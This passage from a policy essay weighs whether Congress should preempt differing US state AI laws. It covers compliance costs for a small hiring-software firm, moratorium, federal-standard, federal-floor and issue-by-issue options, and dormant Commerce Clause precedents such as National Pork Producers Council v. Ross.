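The supporters' case looks stronger for a small company. For example, the employment laws would affect a twelve-person firm that sells applicant-ranking software to employers across the country, even though the frontier laws would not.

Illinois's law on AI in employment, HB 3773, has been in effect since January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker. It forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell people when they use it. New York City has required a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools since 2023. From January 2027, Colorado's replacement law will also apply to the firm as a developer and to its customers as deployers. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), California's legislature has passed SB 947, which would stop employers from relying solely on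 an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Newsom had not acted on it by mid-September. The bill doesn't cover hiring, so it would matter to the firm only if the firm also sold software for managing existing staff, but the firm would have to pay someone to establish that.

These duties don't conflict, so the firm could offer one product everywhere, with a notice to applicants, a plain explanation of each result, a way to correct data and a step for human review. Many of the duties fall on the firm's customers, but they will expect the software to handle much of the compliance and may require that in their contracts.

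Much of the cost is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that understanding and documenting compliance costs $20,000 per jurisdiction. Compliance in five jurisdictions would then cost $100,000, which is 5% of revenue for a firm earning $2 million a year and 0.005% for one earning $2 billion. The small firm might reasonably stop selling in a state where it has only two customers. Those customers would probably buy from a larger competitor, and nobody would record the lost sales as a compliance cost.

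Fewer states are likely to put the firm in this position than hiring-software companies had reason to fear in early 2025. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad laws on algorithmic discrimination in 2026, which removes much of that potential patchwork.

### Estimates of the cost

Supporters of preemption often argue that differing state laws are costly without estimating the cost. In a brief, the International Center for Law & Economics argues from economic theory that each new legal regime adds fixed costs, reduces economies of scale, and shifts effort from innovation to compliance. This is plausible, but the brief gives no figure for what any company has spent or would spend. Much of its evidence also comes from measures that are out of date or never became law: Colorado's original act, a Virginia bill that the governor vetoed, and an audit requirement that New York has since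 dropped.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, made a similar case on 1 December 2026. Jones (2026) writes for the association in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that inconsistent definitions, obligations and enforcement standards "can increase compliance costs", but again does not say by how much.

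In 2024, California's privacy agency estimated that draft regulations on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in their first year. The agency narrowed the rules before adopting them. The estimate covers one state and combines AI rules with other requirements, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of differences between state laws.

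More cost estimates exist for privacy law, because states have been passing differing privacy statutes since 2018. The California attorney general's office commissioned the consultancy Berkeley Economic Advising and Research to assess the state's first such law. The consultancy estimated in 2019 that businesses would spend up to $55 billion in total on initial compliance, with each firm spending from about $50,000 if it had fewer than 20 employees to $2 million if it had more than 500. That is $5,000 per employee for a firm of ten and $400 for a firm of 5,000, which supports the claim that compliance costs small firms more relative to their size.

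The estimate closest to the patchwork argument came in 2022 from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank funded partly by technology companies. It estimated that if all fifty states had privacy laws, those laws would cost out-of-state businesses a total of $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or over $1 trillion in ten years. Small businesses would pay $20 billion to $23 billion of the annual total.

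These figures are a poor guide to the cost of differing AI laws. Privacy laws apply to a great many businesses that hold customer data, while the frontier laws apply to only a handful of developers. The $1 trillion estimate also depends on how much work a company has to repeat for each state. If it already meets California's privacy rules, complying with a similar law elsewhere might cost little more than a legal review. And the Berkeley estimate measures the cost of having a privacy law at all, most of which would remain under an equally strict national law. To measure the cost of the patchwork, a study would have to compare companies' spending under several differing laws with their spending under one equally strict law.

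### Investment and company conduct

Critics also note that when the news site TechCrunch asked companies in June 2025 about state laws that had held them back, the companies did not name one, even though they were telling Congress the problem was urgent. But silence towards a reporter is weak evidence, and companies were mostly complaining about laws they expected. Colorado's act had not taken effect, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was yet law.

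Core Points' *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* argues from the industry's conduct that state laws do not seriously threaten it. Venture capital investment in American AI start-ups reached $211 billion in 2025, up 85% in a year, and the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions on infrastructure. The newsletter argues that a seriously threatened industry would have accepted real federal rules in exchange for preemption. Instead, advocates of preemption began with the 2025 moratorium, which offered nothing in return. Similarly, in 2022 advertising and technology companies opposed important parts of a federal privacy bill that would have overridden state laws, after years of asking for a national standard.

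The investment figures count against the claim that state laws are stifling American AI, but investment might have been even higher without those laws. A reader replying to the Core Points essay raised this objection, then asked for a single demonstrable case of a state law holding back a technology company. That request is fair, though the firms most likely to have an example may be small ones that nobody has asked. The national total is also a poor measure of how those firms are doing, because one deal with a company the size of OpenAI can outweigh thousands of small deals. And 2025 was too early to measure the effect of the frontier laws.

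Lobbying is also weak evidence that the state laws impose little burden. A company that prefers them to a strict federal law may still find them expensive, as long as it expects the federal law to cost more. The industry is also divided. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the RAISE Act, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, while a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to campaign against the legislator who wrote it. All of these are large organisations that can afford lawyers in every state. Their conduct is reasonable evidence that the largest developers can tolerate the present laws, but it gives very little evidence about the burden on small firms, such as a twelve-person company selling hiring software.

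## Does that burden justify overriding state law?

If the twelve-person hiring-software firm does lose some customers because state laws differ, Congress has a reason to act, but it must still choose how. It could block state laws now and write federal rules later, preempt state laws in exchange for a federal standard, set a federal minimum that states may exceed, or override particular kinds of state law once they cause trouble. The choice depends at least as much on what one expects from Congress as on the size of the burden.

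### Halting state laws now

In a 2024 paper, Adam Thierer suggested a moratorium modeled on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. Supporters think the country can do without AI-specific rules for a while. *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, points out that existing laws on discrimination, housing and child safety already apply to AI. It also argues that a rule based on a wrong guess about AI does more harm than one that goes out of date, because the mistaken rule changes what companies build and nobody sees the products they would have built instead. The foundation accepts that comprehensive AI legislation may be desirable one day, but doubts that fifty legislatures will wait until then.

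Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025) that companies can exaggerate a new technology's dangers because few people know enough to check. He says some companies then use the fear to lobby for rules that hurt open-source competitors, and that a moratorium would give regulators time to learn. Ng concedes that ten years was perhaps too long, and suggests a two-year moratorium on only the most problematic proposals.

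His own examples weaken the case for preemption. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and Texas legislators heavily cut their AI bill before passing it. Both states corrected themselves without a federal ban, as New York later did with the RAISE Act.

A moratorium would also leave a patchwork of state laws. Generally applicable laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection differ between states too, and courts would have to work out how each applies to AI. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks these older laws will distort the spread of AI far more than transparency reports from frontier labs will. *AI #143* (2025), an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, quotes him at length and agrees with nearly all of what he says.

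### Preempting only with a federal standard

Hammond's think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, supports preemption in exchange for a national framework. Its paper *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes a consensus after the moratorium fight that Congress should not preempt state laws without one. One of its examples is age checks for chatbots, which the foundation says are hard for states to run separately. It argues that a national system could protect children better and simplify compliance. The foundation liked most of the White House framework of March 2026, but noted that it had no transparency or safety-testing requirements for frontier companies and no protection for whistleblowers.

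Hammond would let federal rules for frontier models replace state laws that do similar things, but not state laws on unrelated uses of AI. In November 2025 he doubted that anything yet needed overriding, and called the effort "preemptively preempting".

Replacing state AI laws with a federal standard is also constitutionally safer than only blocking them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Congress has typically replaced the state laws it preempted with a substantive federal rule, and that the Supreme Court requires preemption to come with a federal scheme governing private conduct. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal ban on states authorising sports betting because the ban gave orders only to the states. It distinguished the Airline Deregulation Act, which it read as giving airlines a federal right to set their own fares. A moratorium on state AI laws without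 a federal standard would risk being struck down too, though it might survive if a court found a similar right in it.

The weakness of trading preemption for federal safety rules is that the rules then depend on a deal. An op-ed in Fortune (2026) warned that the quarrel over preemption could stop Congress from passing safety rules it ought to pass anyway. Congress could pass those rules without preempting state laws, which in practice would set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

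### Setting a federal floor

In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, proposes federal minimums for existential safety, national security and harms that cross borders, with states free to go further. He points out that Congress has not passed a general privacy law in the internet's entire history. He argues that even a much better Congress would miss things, and that many legislatures working in parallel will address problems that one regulator would not. He opposes even the three-year preemption in the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act.

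If Congress sets the rule too low, a federal floor is safer than a ceiling because any state can still protect its own residents with a stricter law. Under a ceiling, everyone has to wait for Congress to amend the federal law.

But a floor removes almost none of the burden, because the hiring-software firm would still have to check what each state had added. Weinberg answers that compliance costs frontier companies a negligible amount and that the laws that apply to smaller ones mostly require notices and transparency. That is a reason to doubt that the burden is serious, but a floor still wouldn't reduce it. Anyone who thinks the burden is serious will want a ceiling on at least some subjects. The best candidates are probably subjects like the format of an incident report, where companies gain a lot from uniformity and the public loses little if a state can't demand more.

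### Preempting issue by issue

In *AI Federalism*, Charlie Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law and AI tries to identify which subjects those are, and when. He argues that the United States has always divided authority over new technologies gradually. Cities regulated electricity first, and states began taking over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales of power, Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have drawn that boundary in the 1880s, when power had to come from a generator within a few miles.

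He draws four rules from this history:

- Congress should preempt only as much as it regulates. A federal transparency law could replace state transparency laws, but not state laws on self-driving cars.
- The categories of state law it overrides should be fairly narrow and well understood.
- If Congress wants neither level of government to regulate something, it should decide that deliberately, not promise to write the rules later.
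- Preemption should be short enough to let Congress and the states adjust. Bullock thinks even three years may be too long for AI, and suggests two.

Dean Ball's proposal in *Be It Enacted* comes fairly close. As Bullock describes it, large developers would face federal transparency duties slightly stronger than the states' own. In exchange, for three years states could not regulate algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or "mental health". Bullock thinks the last category is much too broad, since Ball probably had only AI therapy in mind.

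The Great American AI Act was a harder case. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but still opposed it as written. He wanted federal law mainly to improve the auditing of frontier developers, which has little to do with the patchwork. Illinois requires these audits, but developers choose and pay their auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to set standards for them. Developers will tend to hire the auditors who give them the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest, and Bullock would gladly have given up the state frontier laws in exchange.

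He objected that the draft would override much more. It barred state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", and he expected courts to judge a law by its effects, whatever its drafters called it. The draft might then preempt a chatbot law that companies could satisfy only by retraining a model, even if the law was addressed to the chatbot's operator.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* (2026), a reply in the newsletter Out of Control, accuses Bullock of repeatedly dropping the word "model". A few companies train frontier models, while a huge number build applications on them, and the draft expressly left states free to regulate the applications. An operator can usually meet a child-safety law with filters, parental controls and instructions to the model, without retraining it.

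The reply's reading is better for most existing laws, including Idaho's chatbot law, which both writers discuss. The reply concedes that the draft would probably cover California's training-data law and some of the state's privacy regulations. But Bullock was more worried about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when AI will be more capable. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, moved closer to his position by limiting preemption to catastrophic risk, but it dropped the expiry date.

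### Mowshowitz's case for waiting

Mowshowitz argues that blocking the states would leave AI without meaningful regulation, because Congress probably won't provide any. Senator Blackburn made a similar point when she abandoned the 2025 moratorium. As Core Points recounts, she said Congress had failed for decades to legislate on digital privacy, children's safety and deepfakes, while the states had acted.

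He also noted that the moratorium covered state laws already on the books. If Congress can void a state law after it passes, he argued, it doesn't have to block the law in advance. It could wait until a state law caused trouble and preempt it then, or preempt one kind of law at a time as it became ready to regulate that subject itself.

In *AI #143*, written when the draft executive order leaked, Mowshowitz called this the kind of problem that the American system can "muddle through". He observed that opponents of early AI regulation also argue for waiting when they say that governments should hold off until there is evidence of harm from AI. He thinks waiting is much safer with state laws, because legislators can repeal a bad statute, but people may get no second chance after losing control of an AI system more capable than they are.

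He also worried that once a moratorium was in place, the companies would have what they wanted and most of the leverage would pass to the executive branch, which could ignore the federal rules or enforce them selectively against companies it disliked. The rules would therefore have to work without further legislation, even under officials who did not want to enforce them. With strong transparency rules, he could see a case for a moratorium of two or three years, but he considered ten years unacceptable.

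The White House framework did not meet those terms. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the framework's protections against federal censorship, but wrote that it overrode state laws in the most important places and replaced them with "essentially nothing". He could imagine accepting a well-written bill based on the framework if states kept their laws on frontier risks.

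Supporters of early preemption have two good replies. The first is that companies will start complying with state laws before Congress acts. The Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* predicts that firms selling nationally will default to California's rules. By the time Congress acts, they will have redesigned products and hired compliance staff, and they won't recover that money if the rules are repealed. The second, which Bullock concedes, is that premature regulation can lock an industry into a bad path. How much these problems matter depends on the gap between a law's passage and its effective date. Colorado replaced its act before anyone had to comply, but SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it.

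The other reply is that Congress may be unable to preempt later. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption needs a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of government involved. In late 2025, Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to reach sixty votes. Mowshowitz's claim that Congress can "always press that button" is too confident, since Congress has never overridden the states' differing privacy laws.

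Congress has overridden a patchwork of state laws before. In 2003, after more than thirty states had passed laws on junk email, it overrode most of them with the CAN-SPAM Act, about two weeks before a much stricter California law was due to take effect.

The sixty-vote threshold also counts against a moratorium. A Congress too divided to preempt in 2028 would probably be too divided to write the federal rules that moratorium supporters promise for later, so whatever Congress does first is likely to last. A state legislature can repeal a law that turns out badly, as Colorado's did, but a bad moratorium would stay in force until Congress ended it or it expired. This difference favours Mowshowitz's side, although a Texas company harmed by a Colorado law may have little influence over Colorado's legislature.

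### Rejecting a decent state law

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, University of Houston law professor Peter Salib (2025) defended the RAISE Act, as it then stood, to people who want rules on catastrophic AI risk but keep opposing the bills that contain them. Critics complained of vague terms, limited enforcement resources and costs that fall harder on small firms. Salib replied that these objections apply to almost any law. RAISE covered only companies spending over $100 million on training, and let them choose their own safeguards. He argued that because the critics thought most AI bills were terrible, they had little reason to expect a better one from Congress, and that rejecting RAISE would more likely bring a worse law or none.

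He observed that no state then had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk, so the first one could not create a patchwork. Later states might copy it, and if they wrote conflicting laws instead, Congress could still preempt them.

Events over the next year partly supported Salib's argument. New York copied much of California's law, and Congress has still not passed a federal one. But vetoing SB 1047 and holding out for changes to RAISE both led to narrower laws, so someone who thought the original bills too strict would say that resistance worked. Salib's argument is stronger for Congress than for the states, where legislators can return with a revised bill the next year.

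### When one large state sets the rule

Frazier and Thierer objected that SB 1047, a California bill, would in effect bind the whole country. That objection can apply even when there is no patchwork. If California had the only AI law in the United States, Texans might still live under it, and a second state copying the law exactly would not help them.

The legal version of this complaint relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not burden that trade too heavily even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. A state generally can't favour its own businesses over outsiders. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), it also can't impose burdens on interstate trade that are "clearly excessive" compared with the law's local benefits. Some courts also strike down laws that control transactions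 wholly in other states.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement. The state imports nearly all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The Supreme Court upheld the law. Farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. All nine justices refused to treat a state law as automatically invalid because of its effects elsewhere. They disagreed about the burden, and six wanted to keep the *Pike* test.

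*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, argues that some state AI laws are still vulnerable to constitutional challenge. It says AI developers lack the pork farmers' options. A developer that releases an open-source model can't keep other people from using it in New York. It also can't confine a safety assessment to one state, and if the product is free, it has no price to raise. The paper also doubts that safety protocols and audits do much for a state's residents, which would weaken the case for these laws under *Pike*, where courts weigh a law's benefits against its burdens. It concludes that states should regulate harmful uses within their borders and leave model development to Congress.

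Perault and Ramaswamy's argument works best for a small open-source developer, but the main frontier laws reserve their heavier duties for very large companies. The four dissenters in the pork case, who would have let the farmers' claim proceed, had an estimate that costs would rise by 9.2%. Perault and Ramaswamy offer no comparable figure for a frontier law. In a LawAI commentary on the executive order, Bullock writes that the best-known frontier laws and the laws the order refers to would probably survive, but that a law exempting in-state developers to give them an advantage probably would not.

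Even if a state law survives a dormant Commerce Clause challenge, Congress can override it, and may reasonably decide that the whole country should choose the rules for frontier models. That reason would justify preempting only laws with large effects outside the state, not a state's rules for its own landlords and employers.

### What the precedents support

The Internet Tax Freedom Act, Thierer's model for the AI moratorium, restrained the states without replacing their rules with federal ones. But it barred only taxes on internet access and taxes that singled out online commerce, and it let states already taxing access continue. The AI moratorium was far broader. The tax moratorium was originally set to last three years, but Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016, so an expiry date on an AI moratorium might not hold either.

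Congress had decades of experience with airline regulation when it decided, in the Airline Deregulation Act, that competition would serve passengers better than federal or state control of fares. Bullock points out that the act left most state aviation law in place, including rules on airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage. A closer parallel to the AI moratorium would be a ban on all state laws regulating aeroplanes.

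Critics of preemption want states to remain "laboratories of democracy". Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, argue that states can test different rules quickly and that Congress can learn from the results. They add that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already cope with local regulation. Those industries are poor examples, because federal law already limits the states in several of them. For example, if a federal safety standard covers some aspect of a car's performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical.

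Their point about learning has better support. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the Great American AI Act would "elevate" leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to national standards. Bullock found that parts of its transparency section came almost word for word from SB 53. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, California could not have enforced SB 53, and Congress could not have drawn on experience with it. A federal ceiling that replaced the state laws would bring back the same problem, because states could no longer try out the next version. Bullock therefore wants any preemption to expire quickly.
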